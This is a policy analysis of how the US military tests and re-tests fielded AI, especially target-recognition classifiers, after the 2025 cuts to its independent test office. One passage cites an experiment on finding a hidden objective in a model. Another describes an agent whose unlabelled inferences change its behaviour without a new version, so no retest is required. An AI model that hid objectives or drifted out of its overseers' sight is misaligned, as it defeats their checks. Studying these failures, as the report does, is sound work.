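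The office had wanted to do more at this stage. In an April 2023 plan, DOT&E set a goal of "dynamic testing and monitoring of programs throughout operations and sustainment" and called for adequate assessments of AI's operational and ethical performance. Its progress report for fiscal 2024 lists a shared platform for AI testing, a library of software test tools, a workshop on troops' trust in AI, and finished policies on AI and software. These could all have supported ongoing validation, but none was itself a check of a fielded model.

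The introduction to the March 2026 report lists seven priorities, and monitoring through sustainment isn't one of them, although the office still plans to use data from that period. Elsewhere in the report, DOT&E recommends collecting data during sustainment to track changes in survivability and in suitability, which covers matters such as reliability and training. It doesn't mention effectiveness there, which would presumably include a classifier's accuracy.

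### The reorganisation of May 2025

Hegseth told DOT&E to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, cut its civilian staff, and end contractor support within seven days. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. Twenty of the 126 were already vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

GAO, the congressional audit office, examined the results between January and June 2026. The breakdown of civilian posts in its report, GAO-26-108859, shows a partial recovery.

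| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89, which is 37 short of the 126 posts. The missing posts may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, according to Military Times (2026). One covered networks, space and missile defence, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by its name, the second may have handled some of the AI work, but it isn't clear who took it over.

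The remaining action officers, who each follow particular weapons programmes, told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one gap. That matters for systems such as the F-35's radar-recognition files, which DOT&E used to examine in detail.

Ending contractor support also interrupted access to test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and a stoppage on its contract disrupted DOT&E's access for about two months. Such a gap is a particular problem for re-testing, because without the earlier results a tester can't tell whether accuracy has dropped. GAO raised the question for Congress of whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository.

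The office's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general. After the staff cut, action officers of lower rank took on the deputies' jobs alongside their own. According to the committee members' letter, GAO found that the services had taken DOT&E seriously partly because of the senior posts.

GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity and raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Much of the evidence for that risk comes from the office's own staff, who know the work well but have an interest in defending it. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught.

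### How many programmes are still on the list

Published accounts disagree about DOT&E's oversight list, the set of programmes whose tests it supervises. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025, and that the office then removed 90. The figures in GAO's report show that 173 was the number left after the cut:

| Fiscal year | Programmes on the list |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 237 |
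| 2022 | 243 |
| 2023 | 266 |
| 2024 | 265 |
| 2025 | 173 |

DOT&E gives the same figure, 173, for 30 September 2025, four months after Hegseth's order. The list shrank by 92 programmes, or about 35%. POGO's figures, which fell from 251 to 152, are lower because they count only the programmes listed for operational testing. Some weapons remain on the list only for live-fire tests. They include the Army's new XM7 rifle, even though DOT&E had found that the rifle and its electronic sight would probably not complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

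Some of the 92 programmes lost oversight for reasons other than DOT&E's shortage of staff. Some had finished their tests, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of them. But the list shrank proportionally less than the staff did. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut, nearly six with 30 posts, and nearly four with 45. These ratios are rough, because the posts include administrative staff and the dates don't match exactly.

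Oversight is thinnest for weapons that the Pentagon buys through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The number overseen before the reorganisation doesn't appear to be public, so the cuts may not be the main reason that so few are on the list. The law doesn't explicitly put these programmes under DOT&E's oversight, and GAO asked whether Congress should change that.

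### The AI strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out a plan for an "AI-first" force in a memorandum of 9 January. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which in AI research usually means that a system does what its developers and users intend.

Hegseth directed the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that the armed forces can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A company's ability to deliver in time is to be a main criterion when the Pentagon buys models. The memorandum doesn't specify which tests a model must pass in those 30 days. The target covers "frontier" models, which usually means the most capable general-purpose systems, such as large language models. It may not apply to a specialised vision model that detects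 tanks, since developers generally don't release such models to the public.

A passage on "blockers" lists testing alongside data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. Hegseth wanted to eliminate whatever blocked work in these areas and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He created the Barrier Removal Board for this purpose. It meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

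This distinction preserves the core of DOT&E's authority, since the board can't waive the report that Congress must receive before full production. But most of the duties to monitor and re-test AI after fielding come from Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101, which are the Pentagon's own policies. On a plain reading, the board could waive those duties wherever they don't repeat a law. It is less clear whether the board could do so if DOT&E objected, because the law makes the test director independent of the under secretary who runs the board, and the memorandum doesn't cover how to settle a conflict between them.

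The strategy also changes what managers have to measure. It orders monthly reports on how quickly its seven leading projects deploy AI, and it requires measures of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Later funding is to depend mainly on use and mission effect. The chief AI office could count error rates as part of mission effect, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. A vision model that analysts used every day could do well on speed and use even if it missed half of the enemy's vehicles.

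Other parts of the strategy could make re-testing easier. The chief AI office can order the release of Pentagon data to authorised users, and anyone who refuses a request must give reasons within seven days. That might have helped the Maven team when the Navy was slow to hand over data from its patrol aircraft. The strategy also calls for better simulations that use operational data, and for systems built from replaceable parts, which could let engineers remove a faulty model without replacing the rest of the system.

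### What the board has waived

No public source appears to name a test requirement that the board has waived. An August commentary in War on the Rocks (2026), which follows the strategy closely, credits the Pentagon with the overdue removal of barriers to AI over the previous 18 months, but identifies no waiver by the board. The board may have granted waivers in private, or programme managers may not have needed any because the rules already give them so much freedom.

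Officials have described testing as an obstacle. In a speech at SpaceX that January, Hegseth said barriers in testing and other areas were "now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He added, "we are blowing up these barriers." But a manager who hears this may ask for fewer tests without applying for a waiver, so there would be no board decision to find.

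Adoption has also been slower than promised. Hegseth said in the same speech that Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service later that month. The Air Force Personnel Center (2026) carried a notice, dated 1 September, of the launch of Grok and ChatGPT on the service. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's leading projects. These delays are not evidence that anyone used the extra time for testing.

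In June, President Trump added to the pressure for speed with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. War on the Rocks reports that the memorandum called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and repeated the one-month target for new models. It also called for standard test methods and a reserve of outside technical experts, and made AI reliability one of its four main aims. But it didn't name an office to check that reliability or direct any money to the work.

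### The arguments for and against the changes

Hegseth justified the reorganisation mainly as a way to reduce duplication and cost. An internal review had found functions at DOT&E that were redundant or not required by law, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The point about duplication has some force, since the services have their own test organisations and test weapons whether or not DOT&E oversees the tests. The committee members answered that the Pentagon had given them no analysis to support the decision. They asked it to provide one, along with the basis for the savings estimate, by 26 August 2026.

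Critics see the overlap as the purpose of the office, because a service that has spent years on a weapon has reason to want it to pass. DOT&E, for example, told the public about the funding cut for flight tests of the F-35's mission data. But even when the office was fully staffed, its criticism didn't guarantee adequate tests.

The Pentagon's other argument is speed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the board, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." When Hegseth announced wider changes to weapons buying in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept more failed purchases if troops got useful weapons sooner. This trade is reasonable when a prototype fails on a test range, but a classifier that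 fails in use moves the risk back into operations, where its errors may go unnoticed.

Some of the delays are real. According to War on the Rocks, a single security approval takes 12 to 18 months, which makes little sense for software that changes every few weeks. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) reports GAO's finding that outdated test policies hinder rapid delivery. But GAO recommended earlier and more frequent testing, which requires staff.

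The dispute also predates the current administration. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes an earlier effort in Congress to find out whether DOT&E was slowing purchases. The director at the time, J. Michael Gilmore, argued that operational tests couldn't give up rigour to save time or money.

DOT&E now supports what it calls integrated testing. Contractors, developers and operational testers usually run separate tests, and the office wants to reduce or even eliminate the barriers between them. One well-planned trial could then serve several purposes, and testers would find faults while they were still cheap to fix. But DOT&E could come to depend more on evidence from people with a stake in the result, because manufacturers take part in developmental tests, though they can't take part in operational ones. Integrated testing also does little for a model that fails after its surroundings change,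 unless the shared data includes verified cases from units in the field.

The office's recent results offer some support for keeping independent tests. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found four of the 11 systems it could assess operationally effective, or 36%. Over the previous nine years, it found 89 of 167 effective, or 53%. With so few systems in 2025, the drop could easily be chance. If the true rate were still 53%, four or fewer of 11 would pass about one time in five. But even at the higher rate, nearly half of the systems did not get a rating of fully effective. In ten of DOT&E's 28 evaluation reports for 2025, early tests or early fielding had produced too little data for a full assessment.

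### What this means for re-testing AI

GAO's findings concern weapons programmes in general, and its summary doesn't single out AI. GAO didn't count how often anyone had re-tested a fielded model. There also appears to be no public figure for how many of the 15 rapid efforts under oversight, or of the roughly 95 outside it, use machine learning.

The cuts can't explain why re-testing was rare in earlier years. When Hegseth signed his order, DOT&E's manual on AI was so new that the office had had little time to build a routine around it. The cuts more plausibly affected the routine that would have developed, because an action officer with twice as many programmes, some of them in an unfamiliar field, is less likely to notice when a programme manager sets a loose trigger for re-tests.

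The clearest AI-specific criticism is War on the Rocks' argument that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate language models on the scale required. The Responsible AI Office, part of the chief AI office, began work on clearer test procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff. According to the commentary, DOT&E hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The Pentagon relies instead on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. This is one commentary's judgement, but it is consistent with DOT&E's manual, which excludes generative AI.

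Frequent model replacement adds to testers' work. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon went from one to eight companies that could supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks. If each released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 models a year to examine, not counting re-tests in new conditions. Checks in the field would also go out of date quickly. If a unit needed two months to collect and verify 86 cases, it would learn how accurate its model was only about a month before the next one replaced it.

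War on the Rocks also argues that tests would speed up adoption, because operators avoid systems they don't trust. That may be true of some operators, but Patriot crews trusted their system despite years of worrying test results. Commanders may readily adopt an untested model if it helps them work faster.

### Attempts to restore oversight, and the loss of public reports

Congress has resisted the cuts. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Legislators also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its work, but it had not reported by May 2026. A House version of the next defence act, as listed by Bill Sponsor, has a section on the office's deputy directors. Congress had not passed that act when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027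 budget request.

Two reviews could produce better evidence. In June 2026, DOT&E was analysing its own staffing and workload, and the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) announced a follow-up evaluation of earlier recommendations on AI. The announcement doesn't specify whether the evaluation will cover tests of models already in use.

The public has lost easy access to DOT&E's findings. By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the committee members' letter. A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the Pentagon's defence that cuts to the office would save money. POGO (2026) has put copies of the old reports and oversight lists online.

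The committee members believe the removal conflicts with the law. The provision they quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, with no controls on its distribution. It doesn't mention a public website, so the Pentagon might comply by sending the report only to Congress. Legislators could then publish it, but outsiders would depend on them to do so.

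## Why armed forces seldom re-examine what they have fielded

Re-testing was rare long before the cuts to DOT&E, and the older explanations mostly concern incentives. The person who could order a re-test often gains little if the system passes and has a lot to lose if it fails.

Some of these incentives are documented in audits, contracts or the accounts of named witnesses. Others are inferred from related facts, and a few are speculative. Most of the direct evidence comes from American weapons that were still in development. Applying it to AI already in use requires a further inference, since nobody appears to have surveyed programme managers on why they do or don't re-test fielded classifiers.

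### Money and careers follow delivery

The budget incentive is well documented for weapons buying in general. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a process that rewards a fast start. The Pentagon awards large development contracts and commits money quickly so that a programme doesn't lose it to a competitor, and officials often measure success by money spent. In one case, the Army's augmented-reality headset programme produced nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions, which didn't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

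Contracts can also reward delivery. The F-35 programme paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve on-time delivery, yet a contractor could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee. No public contract for a military classifier appears to pay the vendor for keeping it accurate after delivery, though unpublished contracts may do so.

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy creates the same incentive for AI through monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy. Checking accuracy after fielding may also lack a clear budget. Congress generally funds development, purchase and operation through separate accounts, so funding for a re-test after development may have to compete with funding for fuel and spare parts. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the F-35 programme's decision to cut money for flight-testing new threat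 files.

The effect of re-testing on managers' careers is harder to document, and is inferred from how the Pentagon measures programmes. Managers judged on delivery have an obvious reason to concentrate on it, but no public study appears to compare the promotions of managers who re-tested their systems with those of managers who didn't.

### Managers pay for bad news

The best direct evidence on test results dates from 2000, when GAO's *Best Practices* compared weapons programmes with product development at companies such as Boeing and Intel. A weapons programme had to win funding again in each budget cycle, and a failed test could put that funding at risk. GAO called this a "penalty environment". Managers had reason to postpone difficult tests, limit what they said about the results, and prefer demonstrations to tests with a pass mark. It could seem better not to know about a problem, because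 without valid results a programme's sponsors could still claim whatever performance they had projected.

GAO also quoted a 1995 book by a man who later became the Pentagon's top acquisition official. He wrote that the Defense Department treated testing as a final exam, and that under these conditions "the less testing the better—preferably none at all."

A programme can also run thousands of tests and learn little about how a system performs in the conditions that matter. The SLAM-ER, a Navy missile whose operator guides it using images from its seeker, had more than 6,200 development tests. Test crews knew the missile so well that they could work around its faults, and for one test the ground crew heated the target area to help the heat-sensing seeker. When ordinary users fired the missile in operational testing, only five of 11 attempts succeeded. The seeker had trouble finding and tracking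 targets, partly because of problems that had already led users to reject an earlier version. A classifier's developer could make its tests similarly easy by choosing clear images.

The companies in GAO's comparison had different incentives, because they expected to pay for faults that reached customers. Intel more than tripled its validation staff after a mathematical error in its first Pentium chip, because replacing millions of faulty chips would have been ruinous. DuPont often rewarded teams that could show their own project should no longer be funded. But GAO chose these companies as leading examples, so they don't show how an average company behaves.

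The penalty for reporting bad test results is documented for weapons in development but only inferred for most fielded systems. It may be weaker after fielding, when funding is usually steadier, or stronger, because a bad result raises questions about who approved the system and what units have already done with it. Hawley's account of "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of new Patriot software is the closest testimony from a named source about a system already in service.

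Some of the pressure comes from industry. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) describes draft legislation, much of it written by industry, that would have made DOT&E consider cost and schedule before demanding more realistic tests. POGO campaigns for independent testing, but it cites a GAO review that found the alleged costs and delays of testing exaggerated. GAO's December 2025 review explained that tests get the blame because programmes often begin with optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in testing, then face higher costs and delays when tests reveal deficiencies.

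### A manager's choice, with invented numbers

Suppose a programme manager can order a re-test of a fielded classifier. All the numbers are invented. The test leaves her worse off by 1 unit and has a 0.2 probability of finding a fault. If it finds one, the extra work and loss of standing leave her worse off by another 10 units, while the users avoid losses of 50. She cares about the users, but counts only a tenth of their benefit as her own.

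She expects to gain 0.2 × 5 = 1 and to lose 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so she doesn't order the test. The users would have expected to gain 0.2 × 50 = 10. In general, with cost $c$, probability $p$, penalty $L$, users' benefit $B$ and the share $a$ of it that she counts, her expected result is

$$p(aB - L) - c = 0.2 \times (0.1 \times 50 - 10) - 1 = -2.$$

The term in brackets is negative, so the test becomes less attractive to her as a fault becomes more likely. If she hears that the model has trouble in snow and raises her estimate of the probability of a fault to 0.5, her expected result falls to −3.5, although the users now expect to gain 25. Managers would therefore be less willing to test a model the more reason they had to suspect a fault.

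The table shows what happens when an institution changes one or two of the terms.

| Change | Manager's expected advantage from testing | Does she test? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | No |
| Somebody else pays for the test | −1 | No |
| Finding a fault costs her nothing | 0 | Indifferent |
| Somebody else pays, and finding a fault costs her nothing | +1 | Yes |
| She counts 40% of the users' benefit | +1 | Yes |
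| Skipping the test costs her 3 | +1 | Yes |
| Half of undetected faults surface later and cost her 40 each | +2 | Yes |

A larger test budget alone doesn't change her decision, because she still expects a bad result to hurt her. An independent office could decide differently. If it paid for the test, suffered nothing from a failure and counted a fifth of the users' benefit, it would expect to gain 1.

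The last row probably applies better to shells than to classifiers, because a shell that fails to explode is hard to overlook, but people may never notice when a classifier misses a launcher or mistakes a lorry for one.

The example assumes that the test never raises a false alarm, which makes testing look better for the manager than it would be. With a 5% false-alarm rate, she would expect to lose another 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4. The example also leaves out everyone who is neither a manager nor a user. Civilians whom a classifier mistakes for fighters suffer most from its errors, but the manager counts that harm only if a law, a commander or her conscience makes her do so.

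### Short postings

A manager who expects to change jobs before a fault surfaces can expect her successor to deal with it. In the table's last row, she gains 2 by testing. If half of the faults that surface do so only after she leaves, that gain falls to zero.

There is little evidence for this. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, June 2008 testimony to Congress, blamed the "transitory nature of leadership" for undermining reform of weapons buying, but it does not document a decision to skip a re-test. Among the cases, only Patriot provides anything similar, and there Hawley complained about operators who moved on before they became proficient.

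Turnover could also encourage re-testing, because a manager who finds a fault in her first month can attribute it to her predecessor and so faces a much smaller penalty. Both effects on re-testing are speculative.

### What vendors control

A tester can count a classifier's errors without seeing inside it if she has permission to run the exact version in use, a set of images with known answers, and a record of the labels and confidence scores. Access to the training data lets her check that the test images weren't among the examples the model learned from. It also helps engineers find out why a model fails.

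Under American procurement rules, the government's rights in software generally depend on who paid to develop it. The government usually gets broad rights to use and share software developed entirely with public money, but it buys commercial software largely under the seller's standard licence. Rights to data are of little use if the contract did not require the vendor to deliver it. A vendor that adapts a commercial vision model could therefore keep its training images and internal test results, and give the armed forces only the software that labels images.

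Vendor control can hinder re-examination. Only the contractor's engineers had tools to identify resets of the F-35's mission systems, so the operational testers couldn't count them on their own. For civilian AI, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints that much of the information needed for monitoring is proprietary. It also cites an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Finding a hidden objective is much harder than counting wrong labels, so the result doesn't mean that a force needs the training data for every re-test.

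It is not publicly known whether contract terms have stopped anyone from re-testing a military classifier. The terms for Maven's vision models are the obvious place to look. NGA offers to accredit vendors' models, which suggests that it can at least make access to them a condition of accreditation. Vendor control is an inferred obstacle to re-testing fielded AI, and the government could remove much of that obstacle by asking for test access before it signs a contract.

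### Secrecy, and the risk of knowing the error rate

Secrecy around test results is documented in nearly every case, from Patriot to Maven, but its effect on the decision to re-test is less clear. It keeps the results from legislators, journalists and outside engineers who might ask why nobody has checked a model since it was issued. It also makes an undetected fault less likely to surface, which weakens the incentive in the last row of the table. But a failure in a classified report embarrasses fewer people, so a manager might be more willing to test if only a handful of colleagues will see the result. Secrecy seems more likely to discourage re-testing than to encourage it, but this is an inference.

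A known error rate could also create legal or political trouble. If a commander has a report showing that a classifier mistakes 10% of buses for military lorries in snow, he will find it harder to call a later strike on a bus unforeseeable. Without the report, he can say that the system passed its tests.

This explanation is speculative. The only support from the civilian research is a remark, quoted by Rao and colleagues, that "legal exposure" discourages AI developers from being open about their data. That remark concerns disclosure rather than the measurement of errors. The reported plan to hold back the Minab investigation until after the November elections suggests that officials worry about publication, but it doesn't show that anyone avoided measuring an error rate.

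The officers who made the allegations about Lavender, however, said that a known error rate of 10% helped the army approve mass use, because it made the mistakes seem acceptable. Ignorance of the error rate may also be a weak legal defence, because Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. A force that could easily have measured its classifier's errors may struggle to explain why it didn't.

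### Wartime tempo

The most direct testimony about why armed forces seldom re-examine AI in use points to the pressure of war, though nearly all of it comes from unnamed people. According to the officers who described Lavender, the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants to save time. In the Minab case, sources told reporters that commanders, out of "expediency", approved targets whose records had been flagged for review. Both accounts describe people dropping a check because it was slow, though neither describes a decision to cancel a classifier's re-test.

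Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, warned that the race to deploy AI before China could lead the Pentagon to skimp on testing (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). He expected updates in a conflict to come within hours or days, and doubted that each one could go back to a central test facility "in the heat of war". He suggested training people to test AI within their own units.

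Shanahan thought tests were no less necessary under this pressure. He said an outdated model that the enemy had learned to deceive would be "worse than not having AI in the first place". War also produces new images and, sometimes, quick evidence of failure. Ukrainian units that lose drones because a model misses its targets have a strong reason to complain to the developer.

The pace of operations can't fully explain why re-testing is rare, because armed forces didn't re-test thoroughly in peacetime either. The Army had about twelve years between the Gulf War and the invasion of Iraq to correct Patriot's misclassifications. The F-35's test laboratory lacked equipment for years while the United States was not at war with any country that had modern air defences.

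### Which civilian obstacles carry over

Companies and civilian agencies also have trouble monitoring their AI, so not every gap has a military cause. The study by Rao and colleagues comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, the center held three workshops with experts from industry, universities and government, including Pentagon staff, and reviewed 87 papers. The study focuses on generative AI and quotes participants anonymously from notes. It identifies obstacles that practitioners run into but does not measure how common each one is.

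The lack of ground truth, or known correct answers, is the problem that most clearly applies to armed forces too. Participants complained that they lacked good labelled data for measuring performance, and one paper in the review describes correct answers as often delayed, costly or unavailable after deployment. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan, but an army may never learn what was inside a building it destroyed.

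Participants also didn't know who should monitor a system or what drop in performance should count as too large. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Patriot's independent evaluator likewise believed he couldn't demand corrections from the commands in charge of training. May Casterline, who co-chaired the National Academies committee on Air Force AI, told Federal News Network that test procedures were built around fixed points before fielding, after which testers hand an aircraft to the people who will fly it. Her committee wanted one senior official to have the authority to change this and to be liable for the result.

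Scattered logs are another shared difficulty. Participants found it hard to collect records from systems that run on many machines, and the American military has reportedly said it can't tell which strikes used AI. Both are also short of staff who can test AI, and armed forces need those staff to have security clearances.

Other obstacles take a different form in the armed forces. Commercial developers told the workshops that they had little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers would pay for them. The Pentagon is a large enough customer to insist on such tools, so the obstacle is partly what it chooses to ask for. Privacy rules that stop a company from reading its users' conversations matter less for images of enemy vehicles, but classification also restricts access to data. One participant asked how to monitor a system in an "air-gapped" environment, where computers are cut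 off from outside networks and a vendor can't collect performance data over the internet.

Competition affects AI companies and armed forces differently. Participants criticised AI companies that "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences. Companies do this to win customers. Armed forces fear falling behind an enemy, which may have the same result. But an army that issues an unreliable classifier has no customers to lose to a more careful competitor, so it lacks the commercial pressure that made Intel hire more testers.

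### Explanations that don't depend on bad incentives

Managers may have good reasons to skip re-tests, or may be unable to carry them out. The strongest of these explanations is a lack of ground truth, particularly for Maven and Lavender, where the objects belonged to an enemy or to civilians. It does not explain Patriot well, because the Army could have flown friendly aircraft past a battery at any time and known exactly what they were. It also does not explain the F-35, since testers generate the radar signals themselves. Whatever the quality of the one reported check on Lavender, the same staff could have repeated it after the threshold changed.

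The shortage of testers is documented and predates the cuts to DOT&E. But armed forces choose how many testers to employ, and a service that spends billions on weapons without employing enough people to check them has given testing a lower priority. The shortage is therefore partly a result of the incentives, so it isn't a wholly separate explanation for why re-examination is rare.

The priority may still be right. GAO points out that every month of delay leaves troops with older, less capable equipment. A commander with a few good analysts may save more lives by having them look for launchers than grade old images. In the invented example, if withdrawing analysts for the test left the users worse off by more than 10, everyone would be better off without the test.

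This argument is stronger for initial testing than for re-testing. Troops wait while a new weapon goes through its first tests, but they can usually keep using a fielded classifier while somebody checks a sample of its output. The labour may also be modest for a program with more than 100,000 users. If establishing the truth took two hours for each of 86 cases, one analyst could finish in a little over four working weeks. The argument is stronger where each case requires a risky reconnaissance flight or a ground patrol.

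Officials might also answer that they re-test their systems in secret. They surely do in some cases, and the public record underrepresents such tests because routine checks that find nothing don't make news the way friendly-fire inquiries do. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the lack of public evidence of re-tests on Maven. The inspectors general could read classified documents and found no formal sustainment process, which would probably have included any regular schedule of re-tests. No outsider with similar access appears to have reported on Lavender.

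### Why ammunition and F-35 files get checked

The systems that armed forces check most regularly differ from target-recognition AI in several ways that matter to the people involved.

| System | Who suffers from an error | How the force finds out | Best source of ground truth | Checks known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | Mainly the force's own troops | A round fails or explodes early | Firing or dismantling a sample | Routine, lot by lot |
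| F-35 threat files | The force's own pilots | A pilot meets a radar that the aircraft misidentifies | A signal the testers generate | Tests of new versions, often too limited |
| Patriot | Friendly aircrews, and troops whom it fails to protect | An aircraft doesn't return | Flights by friendly aircraft | Tests of software changes |
| Maven's vision models | Civilians, and troops near a missed target | Often nobody finds out | Vehicles in known positions | A few accuracy figures, no published schedule |
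| Lavender, as alleged | Mostly civilians | Often nobody finds out | Independent intelligence on each person | One sample |

Almost every condition favours re-testing ammunition. A defective shell endangers the soldiers who fire it, and they notice when it fails. Written rules require the checks, so an inspector needs a reason to skip one. Her job is to find defects, and a rejected lot doesn't count against her because she neither designed the shells nor promised that they would last. In terms of the invented example, she faces almost no penalty for reporting bad news but a real one for skipping the test.

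Armed forces can more easily reject something they have fielded when they have a replacement. When the Army withdraws one lot of shells, units can usually draw from another. A commander who withdraws a classifier may have to rely on analysts who can't keep up with the video, so he has more reason to doubt the test or put off the decision.

The F-35's threat files share some of these advantages. A pilot's life may depend on them, a new version is an obvious occasion for a test, and the main test unit belongs to the Air Force, not the programme office. But the programme office controlled the money for flight tests and cut the tests. Independent testers and the risk to the force's own side were enough to keep some testing going, but not to make it thorough.

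Even a risk to friendly aircrews may prompt little change while it appears only in exercises. In the case of Patriot, the Air Force restricted the batteries only after three airmen had died. A classifier that endangers friendly troops may get similar attention after an accident. A classifier that mislabels civilian vehicles is less likely to get that attention unless somebody investigates the strikes, and the Pentagon has cut most of the staff who did that work.

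Rivalry between vendors could also prompt re-testing. A company that wants to replace an incumbent's model has good reason to ask for a comparison on fresh images, and will gladly pay for its own part in it. The Pentagon now has several suppliers for many kinds of AI, so it could make more use of this rivalry than it could with a fighter that only one company makes. The rivals would probably lose interest once the contract was signed, and none of them would want to test whether the winning model still worked two winters later if that model might be their own.

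## Proposals for periodic audit and expiring approvals

If approval to use a classifier expired after a set period, someone would have to retest it, whether or not a rival company or the programme manager wanted the result. Since at least 2021, advisers have pressed the Pentagon to keep testing AI after it is fielded, but mostly without specifying how often. Two designs from 2026 come closer to a system of expiring approvals, but neither covers target recognition or has a published trial.

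### Three advisory reports

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, urged every military service to make testing a continuous part of development, deployment, training and maintenance, and to monitor how AI systems behave in operation. A National Academies committee on Air Force AI repeated this advice in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). It found that the Air Force still relied largely on ad hoc tests, so the service can't have put the commission's advice into practice by then.

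The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) proposes that the Air Force build instruments into fielded systems to log how their performance changes. It also proposes giving a general or senior civilian the power and money to change AI testing across the service. According to the report, nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had that power. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but he also held another command and lacked the authority for changes on this scale. As a precedent, the report cites an earlier National Academies study on experimentation, after which the Air Force put one general in charge. The committee considered that a great success.

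The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress requested, focused more on data. The Board observed that testing often stops after the operational tests, even though a force learns much about a system later. It called for new systems to report data from training and operations, and for a repository to store it.

The Board thought current test procedures "generally adequate" for target-recognition software that looks for major combat equipment, because the equipment and the sensors change slowly and training images exist for different environments. It saw more need for speed with jammers against roadside bombs, where the enemy adapts quickly and an update may be needed within hours.

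This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark results, because a unit can move to new ground in a day and an enemy can put up nets overnight. The Board's reasoning is a better guide to how often a force should retrain a model than to how often it should check one.

Some of this advice has become policy. DOT&E's manual of December 2024 requires operational testing of AI to continue after it is fielded, as all three bodies had wanted, though their reports may not have been the cause. It is unclear whether the Air Force appointed its senior official. The repository the Board proposed may not exist, since GAO was still asking in 2026 whether the Pentagon needed its own repository for test data.

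The recommendations all use the word "continuous" without setting an interval, sample size or pass mark, so a programme could claim to follow them with monitoring alone.

### Test evidence that goes out of date

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then examined what each practice assumes about the system under test.

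Test evidence can go out of date even when nobody has declared a change to the system, although people commonly assume it can't. The main concern is AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and a memory of earlier work. In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and hands it from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside real observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The agent's behaviour gradually changes, but nobody has installed a new version, so no rule requires a new test.

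Where tests can't remove an uncertainty, the team proposes to manage it with expiry conditions and a named owner. An expiry condition is a date or event after which evidence no longer counts until somebody renews it. The proposal is only an outline and doesn't suggest how long evidence should last. The team calls the size of change that should prompt revalidation a primary unresolved issue.

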